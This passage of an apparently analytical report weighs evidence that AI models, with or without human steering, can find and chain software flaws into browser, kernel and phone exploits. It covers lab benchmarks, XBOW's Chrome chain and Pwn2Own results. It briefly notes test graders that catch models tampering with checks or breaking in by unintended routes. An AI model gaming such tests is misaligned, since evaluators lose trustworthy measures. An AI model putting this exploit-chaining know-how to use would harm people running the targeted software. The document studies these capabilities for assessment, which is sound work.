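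The division of work is much clearer for an exploit against FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. The researchers used a scaffold, a program that surrounds a model and organises its work. The scaffold started many copies of the model on a machine without internet access and gave each a different source file, beginning with the files the model had ranked as most promising. It told each copy, in a one-paragraph prompt, to find a vulnerability. The researchers also asked for exploits so that they could report the worst flaws first. Several hours later, they had an exploit that gave anyone on the internet complete control of a machine running FreeBSD's file-sharing service. They say that nobody intervened after the first request. The scaffold was the same for every project, so it would probably be allowed as a general-purpose tool under the draft question in the previous section.

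The FreeBSD exploit relied on a single vulnerability, in code where the usual protections happened not to apply. So although it is good evidence about human steering, it is only weak evidence that AI can chain flaws together. The browser exploits crossed more layers, but it is unclear how much help the AI had.

Mythos Preview also built nearly a dozen exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine by chaining two, three or sometimes four flaws. It found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defences. It also found a flaw in software that keeps virtual machines apart, but could not turn it into a working exploit. These published failures make the successes more credible, because a company that only wanted to impress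 would have had little reason to report them.

Outsiders could check very little of this in April, when software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws. Anthropic instead published hashes, short strings computed from documents that will no longer match if a document is changed. The company promised to release the documents after the fixes, within 135 days of reporting each flaw. A hash can show that Anthropic had a certain file in April, but not that the exploit in it works, and Carlini and colleagues themselves point out that the files could be empty.

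### How graded tests work

Unlike a collection of successful exploits, graded tests show how often a model fails, because the testers choose the known flaws in advance, give every model the same information and budget, and count the failures. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported results from two such tests by university researchers, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) added two that Anthropic had built from recent security patches.

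| Test | Flaws | What the model received | Protections | Budget | Mythos Preview's successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 in V8 | The vulnerable engine and the patch | V8 sandbox on, rest of Chrome absent | 300 turns per attempt, three attempts in each of two settings | 21 |
| ExploitGym | 898 in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source projects | Source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | Off in the standard setting | Two hours | 157 |
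| N-day test, Firefox | 18 in the JavaScript engine | The patch, the severity rating and both versions of the engine | Rest of the browser absent | Three attempts of 3 million tokens (word fragments) at each stage | 8 |
| N-day test, Windows | 21 in the kernel | Both versions of the compiled program and Microsoft's advisory | Kernel defences on | Three attempts | 8 |

Much of the work in designing such a test is making sure that successes are genuine. For the lower tiers of ExploitBench, software runs the model's code against vulnerable and repaired versions of the V8 engine and compares the results. For the higher tiers, ExploitBench adds functions to V8 that pose a challenge an exploit can answer only if it has gained the ability being tested. The grader repeats the challenge with memory arranged differently each time, so a model can't pass by reusing an address it saw earlier. Another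 program searches the transcripts for other kinds of cheating. Anthropic ran its own models and sent the transcripts to ExploitBench's authors, who verified the results.

In ExploitGym, the model has to fetch a secret string that its exploit can reach only with higher privileges. An AI judge then decides whether the model used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview fetched 226 strings, but 69 did not count because it had got in some other way. Excluding those 69 is sensible when comparing models on the same problem, but they are still evidence that the model can break in.

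ExploitBench groups 16 abilities into five tiers, which show where models get stuck. Every model that Cheng and colleagues discuss could reach or trigger the flaws. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to build primitives inside the V8 sandbox. Only Mythos Preview reliably escaped that sandbox, in over half of the 41 cases. For 21 flaws, it reached the top tier and ran code of its choice in the engine's process. Only one other model on the scoreboard reached that tier, for two flaws, and it needed a proprietary scaffold. In a real browser, the top tier amounts to control of a single tab.

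Another problem with tests built on old flaws is that the model's training data may contain the answer. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known Linux flaws, it referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs. Memorization can't explain every result, though. For one V8 flaw from 2023, the public exploits worked only some of the time, but the model wrote one that worked almost always. Seunghyun Lee, who co-wrote ExploitBench, had privately discussed the approach the model used with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

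Xiao and colleagues avoided the problem on Windows by choosing flaws from January and February 2026, after all their models' training data ended. The model started as a user with few rights and had to gain SYSTEM rights, which give complete control of a Windows machine. A grader rebuilt each submitted exploit, ran it on a fresh virtual machine and checked which account it ended up with. An AI grader then read the transcript to rule out tricks, such as tampering with the program that reports the account.

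Mythos Preview crashed the kernel through 18 of the 21 flaws and gained full control through eight. The eight exploits cost $15,700 in computing credits, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of those. No other Claude model gained full control in this test. Opus 4.8 came close in several attempts. It had located the kernel and could read and write its memory, but it could not combine these steps into an exploit.

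Xiao and colleagues call the eight results "full exploit chains", and the model did build every step from the flaw to full control. But each chain began with code already running on the machine, so it crossed only the boundary between an ordinary user and the system. That would be the last part of an attack that starts in a browser.

The Firefox test covered the other end of the chain. In the first stage, the models had to cause a crash. Mythos Preview did so for 14 of the 18 flaws and Opus 4.8 for 11. In the second stage, the models started from a crash and had to read a secret file outside the engine's reach. Mythos Preview succeeded for eight flaws, Opus 4.8 for two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 for one each. An attacker couldn't build a full chain simply by adding one of the Windows exploits to one of the Firefox exploits, because the Windows exploits started with the rights of an ordinary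 user, and code inside a browser's sandbox has fewer.

### Why a failed test settles less than a successful one

OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol, working without human guidance, had produced no functional full chain against hardened targets. According to The Hacker News, XBOW used the same model in August, with people directing the work, to build its three-flaw Chrome chain in six days. The two results are compatible, because OpenAI tested what the model could do alone, which didn't show whether attackers could use it to build a Chrome chain.

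A test shows what a model did with a certain budget, set of tools and prompt. A larger budget or better tools or prompts might have produced more, so the result is a lower bound on the model's ability. Anthropic's two March posts on the Firefox test describe it differently. In one, the team says it designed the test to measure the "upper limits" of Claude's abilities, and in the other that it measured the "capability floor" of Opus 4.6. The second description is right, because even a test designed to find the upper limit only shows the best result so far.

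The number of attempts matters most when success is rare. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of exploiting a certain flaw each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. The chance that three attempts all fail is

0.9³ ≈ 73%

so a test with three attempts would usually miss the ability. With 50 attempts, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Xiao and colleagues did make 50 attempts per flaw for the easier task of causing a crash in Firefox, and Mythos Preview succeeded every time for seven of the 18 flaws. For the exploits themselves they made three attempts per flaw, so eight is probably an underestimate. Independence is a generous assumption, however. If a model misunderstands a flaw in the same way every time, 50 failures carry little more information than three.

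Time limits have a similar effect. ExploitGym's results, with a two-hour limit, don't show what a model would do with the six days that XBOW took. Tools also matter, as the proprietary scaffold on ExploitBench suggests, and so does encouragement. In one of ExploitBench's two settings, the software urges a model to keep working if it stops too early, as an attacker presumably would. Carlini and colleagues mention that an outside company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but only with human guidance.

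Published reports of a model's failures also go out of date. Ben Asher and colleagues wrote on 6 March that Claude was not yet writing full chains. By 7 April, others at Anthropic had spent about a month testing Mythos Preview. The March statement may have been correct for Opus 4.6 but already close to wrong for Anthropic's best internal model.

Successes can also mislead, if the model cheated, remembered a published exploit or faced weakened protections. But a tester can check the exploit and the transcript for these errors, whereas no tester can try every prompt and tool that might have turned a failure into a success. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer gives a 20% chance that a model can build a chain alone. If it can, a test would show this half the time. If it can't, the test would report a false success 2% of the time. A success multiplies the odds by 0.5 / 0.02 = 25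 and raises the estimate to 86%. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.5 / 0.98, or about 0.51, and lowers the estimate to 11%.

A failed test is some evidence that a model lacks an ability, and stronger evidence the harder the testers tried. About 350 attempts with varied hints are decent evidence that Opus 4.6 could rarely exploit those Firefox flaws by itself. They are weak evidence about what an expert could do with Opus 4.6, and almost no evidence about what the next model could do.

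### Five chains from an unreleased model

OpenAI reported in September that its Astra model had escaped a hardened browser's sandbox. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), published on 27 October, gives the fullest public account of AI-built exploit chains. It attributes five chains to "an unreleased, internal research model". The table combines Anthropic's account with the checks in The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows and Linux Exploits* (2026).

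| Target | What the attacker needs | Barrier crossed and result | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | One visit to a web page | V8's sandbox and Chrome's outer sandbox; runs code on the computer | Fixed in Chrome 156 on 20 October |
| Safari | One visit to a web page | The separation between websites; reads data from other sites where the user is signed in | Fixed in iOS and iPadOS 26.5.2 on 29 June |
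| Android | The locked phone and a USB connection | The lock screen; copies photos and other data | Anthropic says Google has fixed it; The Hacker News found no public record |
| Windows | A server that answers HTTP/3 web requests | None that gives access; crashes the server, repeatedly if the attacker wishes | Fixed in April; the record names no finder |
| Linux | A server that uses an optional networking feature | The boundary between the network and the system; runs commands with full rights and no login | Fixed on 15 October |

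Not all of these are full exploit chains in the sense used here. The Windows attack causes an outage without giving the attacker access. The Safari and Android attacks expose private data, which is serious, but they cross one security barrier without taking over the device. Only the Chrome and Linux exploits let an attacker run code on the target.

The Chrome chain is the strongest case because its steps are public and match the layers in the browser's design. The first flaw let the exploit corrupt memory in V8. The second let it escape V8's sandbox and take over the renderer. The third let it read memory it should not have been able to reach and learn how the more privileged browser process was laid out. The fourth let it run code outside Chrome's sandbox. The chain used one more flaw than Groß's list requires, because the third only supplied information about the browser process. In Anthropic's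 demonstration, the Mac's calculator opened within seconds of the page loading, with no further clicks. Opening the calculator is a harmless way to prove that a web page can start a program on the machine.

The target was also Chrome in its ordinary configuration, so the objection to the Firefox tests does not apply. The Linux exploit is more powerful because it gives an attacker full control of the machine without any action by a user. But it works only against servers that use the optional feature, whereas the Chrome exploit could have worked against anyone who opened a malicious page in an unpatched Chrome on a Mac.

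Anthropic says it reported 62 Chrome flaws that received CVE numbers and were fixed by version 156. All were of high or critical severity, and 13 were sandbox escapes. Google's release notes confirm some of this by crediting "Xinyang Ge of Anthropic, assisted by Claude" with specific Chrome fixes, but the credits do not cover all 62. A sandbox escape on a list of bugs isn't a working exploit, but escapes are among the scarcer parts of a browser chain, and finding 13 makes it less likely that the published chain depended on a single lucky find.

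The Linux chain worked over the network, whereas thousands of scans with Mythos Preview in April had produced no working remote exploit. It would therefore have been a mistake to conclude from the April tests that AI can't attack Linux remotely. The model and the method may both have changed since then, so the new result doesn't prove that Mythos Preview could have succeeded with more effort.

Some of the October chains may be the same exploits as the April ones, published once the fixes were out. In April, Carlini and colleagues published hashes for browser exploit chains, a bypass of a smartphone's lock screen and a remote attack that crashes an operating system. They also mentioned a browser exploit that let one website read another's data. Three of the October chains have the same effects as these exploits, and Microsoft fixed the Windows flaw as early as April. Any duplicates should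 count only once, although the later publication strengthens the evidence because outsiders can now check the fixes.

The main gap is the lack of a detailed record of how people steered the model. Anthropic says the work needed only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement", but The Hacker News points out that the company does not break down what a person did at each step, so readers can't check how much of each chain the model built alone. The initial prompt could have been a one-paragraph general request, as in much of the April work, or several pages of expert advice about where Chrome is weak. "Little" involvement could mean restarting a crashed machine, or noticing a dead end and suggesting the way around it. Now that Google has fixed the flaws, Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by letting an outside examiner read the transcripts of the Chrome work, including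 failed attempts.

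## What do bug bounties and independent demonstrations show?

So far the evidence has come mostly from companies that tested their own models. Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, and the maker of the attacked product checks the reports. In 2026, Google paid its top reward for a Chrome exploit chain that the security firm XBOW built with AI agents. Two other firms, Calif and Hacktron, published AI-assisted browser exploits that crossed fewer layers, although some accounts also called those "full chains".

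### What Google checks before it pays

Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* (March 2025 version) require a report that the company can reproduce reliably. For a high reward, the researcher must also submit an exploit that Google's engineers can run. The rules cover versions of Chrome that have at least reached public testing. For the full amount, a web page must be able to trigger the attack without any action by the user. Google pays only for the first usable report of a flaw it did not already know about.

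These conditions exclude several errors that can spoil a laboratory test. A model that reproduces a published exploit will normally fail the requirement that the flaw be new, and an exploit that works only with the browser's sandbox disabled won't qualify for the top category. The engineers who check the exploit also have a reason to judge it correctly, because they have to repair the product.

Outsiders can look up evidence of a successful report. According to Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, the project assigns a CVE number to an exploitable flaw in the stable version of Chrome when the fix ships. It lists the flaw in the release notes and credits the finder, unless the finder prefers to stay anonymous. Most reports, and any exploits attached to them, become public 14 weeks after the fix.

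The size of a reward is a less reliable guide. SecurityWeek reported that Google had already paid $250,000 for a Chrome vulnerability in 2025. This was then the maximum for escaping the sandbox, and it applied to attackers who were assumed to control a renderer already, so a reporter could earn it with only the last part of a chain. Google changed the rules in April 2026, and Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* describes the new top category as full-chain exploits of the browser process on the latest operating systems and hardware. XBOW's award was the first under these rules.

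Google phased out its bonuses for certain partial exploits after a surge of AI-driven submissions but kept the reward for a full chain, SecurityWeek reported. This is a modest sign, but it suggests that Google had come to see partial exploits as plentiful and full chains as still scarce. Google has since raised another reward, quadrupling its basic payment for memory-corruption flaws to $2,000 in October, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*.

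A bounty does not establish whether a person or an AI did the work. Google pays for the quality of the report and the harm the flaw could do, neither of which depends on how many prompts an engineer typed. The public has to rely on the winner's own account of how much a human steered the AI.

### XBOW's six-day Chrome chain

XBOW sells a platform that automatically searches for exploitable flaws. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) is the company's technical account of its exploit chain, which Dolan-Gavitt built with AI agents from 2 to 7 August. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. XBOW later calculated from its usage logs that the model charges for those six days came to about $40,000.

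The chain used three previously unknown flaws that XBOW found. The first, in V8, gave the attacker control of memory inside the V8 sandbox. The second, in the code that decodes animated WebP images, let the exploit change memory outside that sandbox. The third was in Crashpad, Chrome's crash handler, which runs outside the browser's outer sandbox. Exploiting it let the chain escape the outer sandbox, so a web page could start a program on a Windows computer as soon as the page loaded.

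Google's engineers reproduced the exploit, confirmed the flaws and fixed them, according to XBOW's press release, which ran in Chinese on 蕃新聞 as *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026). The Hacker News compared XBOW's account with Google's release notes, which credit Dolan-Gavitt with two of the three flaws and give the versions that fixed them, dated 25 August and 3 September. The comparison also showed that the press release mistakenly gives the image flaw the V8 flaw's CVE number.

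The image flaw has no confirmed number of its own, possibly because it never reached the stable version of Chrome, since Chromium assigns numbers only to flaws that did. XBOW's published demonstration ran on Chrome Beta, the preview version. If the flaw never reached the stable version, the complete chain might not have worked on the copy of Chrome that most people use, even though the press release estimates that a billion users were affected. That would matter for a question like the one drafted earlier, which requires a stable version, but it would make little difference to whether AI can help build a chain.

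XBOW did not ask one agent for a finished exploit. It ran several campaigns side by side, each with a narrower goal:

- a broad search for vulnerabilities
- memory corruption in V8
- an escape from the V8 sandbox
- an escape from the renderer's sandbox
- the joining of the parts

The agents did the searching, testing and drafting. The researchers picked targets, supplied context, challenged results, redirected unproductive searches and chose which parts to join. They also had the parts built so that one could replace another. This let XBOW swap in a backup when a flaw used in one version of the chain turned out to be a collision, meaning that Google already knew about it.

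Dolan-Gavitt compares the six days with the roughly six to nine months he says a team of four would have needed for a full Chrome chain before large language models. XBOW's first AI-assisted chain took two months. The team of four would have spent 24 to 36 person-months, while one researcher working for six days spends about 0.2. Taken literally, the labour fell by a factor of 120 to 180.

That factor is almost certainly too high. The first figure is an expert's estimate of how long such projects used to take, and the last leaves out the preparation. XBOW took on the challenge at a staff meeting in January, so by August it had months of practice and had already finished one chain. It probably also had a better model, since OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol is dated 9 July. One comparison cannot separate the effect of the model from that of experience. The $40,000 excludes salaries and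 the earlier work.

Even so, the speed is evidence that the agents contributed a great deal. If they had been of little use, one person would have had to find three new flaws and turn them into a working chain in six days. XBOW may also have been fast because it started with flaws from its earlier attempts. Dolan-Gavitt lists the search for vulnerabilities as part of the six days, but only a complete log could rule out this explanation.

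XBOW's chain shows that a model can build an exploit chain in a laboratory when given whatever help it needs, because the target's defences were on and the target's maker checked the result. It is much less clear whether a model can do this with little help.

### Exploits that crossed fewer layers

Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a Chrome exploit that joins five new flaws. Three people worked on it part-time for three months, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They found the first flaw in March 2026, had a demonstration on Windows in early May and made it reliable by the first week of June. Google paid them $117,000 in total.

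Five flaws took Calif less far than three took XBOW. Calif needed three of them to gain control of the renderer and the other two to take over the graphics process. On Windows that process is still restricted, so a barrier remained between the attacker and the rest of the computer. (On Android, Google's rules treat control of the graphics process as a sandbox escape, because the process has no sandbox there.)

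Calif describes the human contribution in unusual detail. To find flaws in the graphics process, the team gave Google's Gemini selected material and asked for a shortlist of exploitable bugs. They then discussed each candidate with it, and they consider their choice of material the decisive factor. The models did most of the tedious tuning that makes an exploit reliable. At one point the team left Claude alone to move the exploit from a test program into the real browser. It tried many strategies and failed, then succeeded immediately after the team gave it a four-word hint.

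Hacktron's first demonstration, in April 2026, had an easier target. Hacktron says its technical chief, Mohan Pedhapati, directed Claude Opus 4.6 in an attack on the version of Chrome built into the desktop program of Discord, a chat service. That version was nine major releases old, both flaws used in the attack were already public, and Discord's main window had no outer sandbox. A real attacker would also have needed a flaw in Discord's website to deliver the exploit. Using the model cost $2,283.

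Pedhapati spent about 20 hours getting the model out of dead ends. He stopped sessions that were going in circles, but he did not explain V8 to the model or operate the debugger. After 27 failed approaches, he stopped letting the model choose the flaw and pointed it to one he judged workable. He wrote that an attacker would need a third flaw for programs that do have the outer sandbox, and that he had run out of patience for guiding the model through another exploit.

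Pedhapati needed much less patience in a test three months later, which he describes in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*. Models had to turn recent V8 fixes into an exploit for Chrome 149. The flaws were again public, because anyone could read the fixes in the source code. GPT-5.6 Sol at its "Ultra" setting finished in three days for $1,596.89, with what he calls "limited nudges". It divided the work among 74 sub-agents, copies of the model that each handled part of the task.

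The exploit escaped the V8 sandbox, but Pedhapati's step-by-step account describes no escape from Chrome's outer sandbox. The exploit still opened the Mac's calculator, which a renderer inside the outer sandbox should not be able to do. Either the outer sandbox was off during the demonstration, or the account omits a step. Pedhapati calls the result a "full renderer exploit", which fits the first explanation better.

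A case from the same month involved new flaws and very little steering, but a different kind of target. Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) reports an attack on WordPress, the software behind many websites, that cost about $25 in AI use. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* adds that the researchers adapted a prompt OpenAI had published for a mathematical problem. They asked for a chain that would let an attacker without a login run code on the server. Calif and Hacktron independently reproduced the attack. The case is good evidence that a model can find and join flaws by itself, but a website does not have a browser's nested sandboxes.

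| Demonstration in 2026 | Layers crossed | Barrier left or missing | Flaws | Human steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW, August | V8 sandbox and Chrome's outer sandbox | None inside Chrome | Three, all new | Targets, context, redirection, joining the parts |
| Calif, March to June | V8 sandbox, then from the renderer into the graphics process | Graphics process still restricted | Five, all new | Choice of material, ideas, checking, some technical hints |
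| Hacktron, April | V8 sandbox | Target had no outer sandbox on its main window | Two, both public | About 20 hours, including the choice of flaw |
| Pedhapati, July | V8 sandbox | No step across the outer sandbox | Public, from recent fixes | "Limited nudges" |
| Searchlight Cyber, July | From a web request without a login to code on the server | Target had no browser-style sandboxes | New | A prompt with the goal and working instructions |

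Calif's *MAD Bugs* reports that Claude, working alone, found a flaw in Ladybird, a young browser without most of Chrome's layers of defence, and wrote an exploit within hours. Calif contrasts this with the months of work it takes specialists to take over a Chrome renderer without escaping its sandbox. Chrome's defences appear to account for much of this difference in effort, so a model's success against a browser that lacks most of them is weak evidence that it could break Chrome.

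### What people called a full chain

Later accounts left out much of this detail. Cyber Security News wrote that the April exploit had achieved a "full chain", though it explained that Discord's main window had no sandbox. The phrase is defensible because two flaws broke every layer this target had. But readers who see "Chrome" and "full chain" together will probably picture an attack on Chrome itself, which would have needed a third flaw.

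There was less excuse for how the July result was described. Pedhapati's article uses both "full Chrome chain" and "renderer exploit", and *Security research & insights*, Hacktron's list of its articles, calls the result a "complete exploit chain". An aggregator then published a summary titled *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra Constructs Chrome Exploit Chain* (ThreatCluster, 2026). Anyone who took these phrases literally would have dated the first full Chrome chain built with a public model to July and credited it to a test that started from known flaws.

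Accounts of XBOW's chain correctly described the layers it broke but sometimes misstated how much people guided the AI. Antipov (2026) wrote in the headline of *ИИ XBOW самостоятельно собрал цепочку взлома Chrome и Windows* that XBOW's AI had "independently" assembled a chain against Chrome and Windows, but XBOW had described its researchers' part in detail. All three flaws were in Chrome, and the attack ended on a Windows computer without breaking any of Windows' own defences.

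Opening a calculator can't settle such disputes either. XBOW's attack and both of Hacktron's ended by opening one, but only XBOW's escaped the outer sandbox.

### How the same model could fail OpenAI's test

GPT-5.6 Sol built no full exploit chain when OpenAI tested it on its own. XBOW succeeded with people working alongside the same model, in an attempt that started only 24 days after the date on OpenAI's system card.

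A small amount of help can make a large difference because a chain fails if any one of its steps fails. Suppose a chain has five steps, and a model working alone has a 60% chance of completing each of them. (The numbers are invented, and the steps are independent.) The chance of a complete chain is

0.6⁵ ≈ 8%

Now suppose that an expert steps in whenever the model is stuck, and that this raises the chance for each step to 95%:

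0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

The same model would usually fail a test alone and usually pass it with an expert's help. Calif's four-word hint is an example of such help. Without the hint, the model would have failed a strict test, even though it could do the rest of the task.

Good organisation produces part of the same effect. If the team prepares two independent routes for every step, a step fails only when both routes fail. This raises each step's chance of success from 60% to 84%, and the chance of completing the whole chain to about 42%. XBOW's backups worked this way, and a program could in theory manage them without an expert.

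Settings and budget may explain some of the gap too. In Pedhapati's July test, GPT-5.6 Sol kept returning to the same failed ideas at its "Medium" setting until he stopped it, but it finished the task at "Ultra". Nobody has published a comparison that keeps the target, settings and budget the same and removes only the human steering, so it is unknown how much of XBOW's success came from that steering.

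### Is expert direction still the scarce part?

Pedhapati believes that exploit development "as we know it is dead" for anyone who can afford enough computing time on a model as good as GPT-5.6. He argues that the work suits a machine because it has a clear start, a clear goal and many intermediate states that software can measure. An agent only has to find the next useful state, and it can discard what fails. He also points out that scores on ExploitBench, the test built on old V8 flaws, rise as developers spend more on each attempt.

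The obvious weakness of this argument is that his own tests began with a list of fixes. Someone who wants a new chain first has to find flaws and decide which of hundreds of suspicious places in the code deserve a week of attention. Those decisions have fewer intermediate states to measure.

Calif holds that such decisions still belong to people. It thinks models excel at repetitive work and at reasoning about a small piece of code, while people are still better at choosing what the model should examine, making judgements from experience, and reasoning at length across many levels of a system. Calif expects the strongest researchers to be those who know how to direct a powerful model. XBOW's account of its division of labour supports this view.

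But Quang Luong, the Calif team member who found all five flaws, had almost no background in browser research before the project. If a newcomer to browsers can supply the direction, the scarce ingredient is not years of experience with Chrome. It may be general security skill, persistence, or help from colleagues.

The two positions are closer than the word "dead" suggests, since Pedhapati also expects judgement to remain human. They differ over how much human judgement is still needed and how many people could supply it. Hacktron's two tests suggest that the amount needed is changing quickly. In April, Pedhapati's job was mainly to notice when the model was stuck in a loop, abandon hopeless sessions and redirect it. By July, the model was doing most of this itself, at least on a task that began with public flaws. This kind of general steering looks easy to automate, but a hint like Calif's,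 which contained the missing technical idea, is harder to replace.

An experiment could separate the views by testing the same model, with the same tools and budget, on ten hardened targets under four conditions: directed by browser-exploit experts, directed by security engineers who have never attacked a browser, restarted by a script when it gets stuck, and left alone. If the experts produced chains and the other conditions produced almost none, expert direction would still be the scarce part. If the engineers did nearly as well as the experts, browser expertise would have lost most of its value. If the script did too, human direction in general would have lost most of its value. Even without such an experiment, complete transcripts would let readers count the technical hints in XBOW's August work and in the chains that Anthropic said in October had needed little human involvement.

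Bounty records offer an easier test. If Pedhapati is right, we should soon see people with no history in browser security submitting full chains, and Google cutting its top reward as it cut the bonuses for partial exploits. The winners should remain a small group of skilled teams if Calif is right, even when everyone can buy the same models.

The number of awards would be a poor measure of this. According to *Pesquisadores usam IA para encontrar falhas no Google Chrome* (2026), from the Brazilian news site Jornal 24 Horas, Google's 2026 rules allow at most four top rewards a year, so a year with forty chains could produce the same count as a year with four. Collisions would lower the count further. In July, Google described how its AI agents propose, criticise and test fixes for Chrome. The faster Google finds and fixes flaws, the more outside chains will lose a link before anyone can submit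 them. The count also lags behind events. XBOW finished its chain on 7 August, but the public didn't learn of it until mid-October.

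## Can hacking contests such as Pwn2Own answer the question?

At a hacking contest, people attack a published list of targets on a fixed date while a judge watches, whereas a bounty programme checks exploits in private as reports arrive. The best-known contest is Pwn2Own, run by the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), the security company Trend Micro's programme for buying vulnerabilities from researchers. ZDI held contests in Berlin in May 2026 and in Cork, Ireland, in October, where contestants won about $2.56 million in total. The results are good evidence that the exploits worked, but they reveal little about what AI contributed, because contestants build their exploits before they arrive.

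### How an entry wins

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) rules for Pwn2Own Berlin require targets to run the latest, fully patched operating systems in their default settings. The flaws must be unpublished and unknown to both ZDI and the vendor, or ZDI may reduce the prize. The contestant has to defeat the target's protections, including any sandbox unless the category says otherwise. A random draw decides the order, and the first team to break a target wins the full prize. Each team gets three ten-minute attempts. Once an attempt starts, nobody may touch the exploit except to show the judge that it worked. The winner then hands over the exploit and a white paper that explains each flaw and the order in which the exploit uses them, and ZDI passes both to the vendor.

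Because of the exception for sandboxes, someone who takes over only Chrome's renderer can still win $75,000. Adding an attack on the Windows kernel raises the prize to $125,000, and escaping the browser's own sandbox raises it to $175,000. A headline about Chrome being hacked could refer to any of these.

Neither the Berlin rules nor the Zero Day Initiative's rules for Ireland require contestants to declare their use of AI, though the registration questionnaire, which is not public, might include a question about AI. Contestants must explain in their white paper how the exploit works, but they don't have to say how they found the flaws or who wrote the code. The rules require an exploit to be "fully automated", meaning only that it runs from a single command, so a person could still have written all of it.

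### Berlin and the flood of entries

*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) gives the organiser's final totals of 47 unique zero-days and $1,298,250. The 2025 contest in Berlin produced fewer than 30 zero-days, according to the news site Security Point Break (2026).

Few of the 47 were part of anything like a browser chain, since many targets were AI tools such as coding assistants. The closest was an attack on Microsoft's Edge, which shares Chrome's code base. Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026) reports that Orange Tsai of the Taiwanese team DEVCORE combined four logic bugs to escape Edge's sandbox and won $175,000, but it does not mention whether AI played a part.

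It does report that close to 100 entries arrived in the last 72 hours of registration, and that ZDI turned away researchers who had working exploits for the first time in Pwn2Own's 19 years. Childs, ZDI's head of threat awareness, told the site that the rise in entries was a direct result of AI, which researchers had used to find bugs and to write their registration documents. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) adds that ZDI closed registration early, on 7 May, but that was the deadline in the rules.

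The 450% in the headline of Security Point Break's article is the year-on-year rise in submissions to ZDI's whole programme, which takes reports all year round. ZDI received five and a half times as many reports, but this does not mean that five and a half times as many teams wanted to compete in Berlin. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) calls the number of contest submissions a record but gives no figure.

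Even a precise count of entries would be weak evidence about exploit chains. One of the two causes Childs named is easier paperwork, since a researcher who already has five bugs but hates writing white papers can now enter all five. ZDI had also expected the AI targets to attract many entries. The quality of the additional reports to the wider programme is doubtful. Childs said ZDI's own AI agents now filter them, so an analyst looks at 20 cases instead of 1,000. If that ratio is at all typical, most of the reports are not worth an expert's time.

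A researcher known as ggwhyp had built a full exploit chain against Firefox on Windows, but ZDI had no room for the entry. ggwhyp reported the flaws to Mozilla instead, which fixed them in a Firefox update released in the week of the contest. Childs confirmed that the update also broke other teams' Firefox entries. Those teams had presumably relied on the same flaw, or on something else that the update changed. The audience therefore never saw at least one Firefox chain that worked that week, and anyone who judged Firefox's security by the results on stage would have been too optimistic. The article's introduction describes the episode as "driven by AI", but it offers no evidence that ggwhyp used any.

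### Ireland and the Pixel 10

ZDI then changed who could take part. Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*, announced that contestants would need at least $15,000 in earlier payments from ZDI, though it would accept up to ten newcomers at its discretion. Registration would close at 80 entries, and the rules limited each contestant to five. The contest received more than 60 entries, with more attacks on phones than ever before, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026).

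That number can't be compared with those from earlier years, because the rules limited it. The rules also exclude some of the most informative contestants. Someone with no record in this field who had become able to build exploit chains by using AI would have had to compete for one of the ten places.

Gibson (2026), in *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*, reports that contestants in Ireland revealed 98 unique zero-days and won $1,262,000. The year before, Childs (2025), in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025*, counted 73 zero-days and $1,024,750 in prizes. The number of zero-days rose by about a third, but part of the rise may come from easier targets, because ZDI had dropped most of the consumer devices and added health monitors, AI infrastructure and coding assistants.

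The attacks on Google's Pixel 10 are more relevant. *Pixel 10 Hacked 3 Times at Pwn2Own Ireland Despite Patches* (Jungco, 2026) reports that three teams remotely hacked a fully patched phone. The Japanese team Ikotas Labs combined several flaws and won $300,000, the largest prize of the event. *98 уязвимостей за три дня. Pwn2Own раздал участникам больше $1,26 млн* (Antipov, 2026) lists the other two awards, $150,000 for the security firm Xint and $112,500 for a team that chained two bugs.

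A remote attack had to start from a web page in the phone's default browser or from a radio connection such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and it had to escape any sandbox it encountered. The Pixel exploits were therefore probably full exploit chains. The layers they crossed are harder to identify because the technical details will not come out until January 2027, after vendors have had 90 days to prepare fixes.

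Neither Gibson nor Antipov mentions AI in connection with the three exploits, though Xint does work on AI. Three weeks before the contest, *Any Android App Can Shut Down the Phone* (Martin, 2026) described how the firm had found a flaw in a Pixel driver within three hours and without the source code. Xint filed the post under "AI for Security". It is therefore plausible that AI helped with the firm's contest entry, but the post doesn't show how much or with which part.

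### What contestants used AI for

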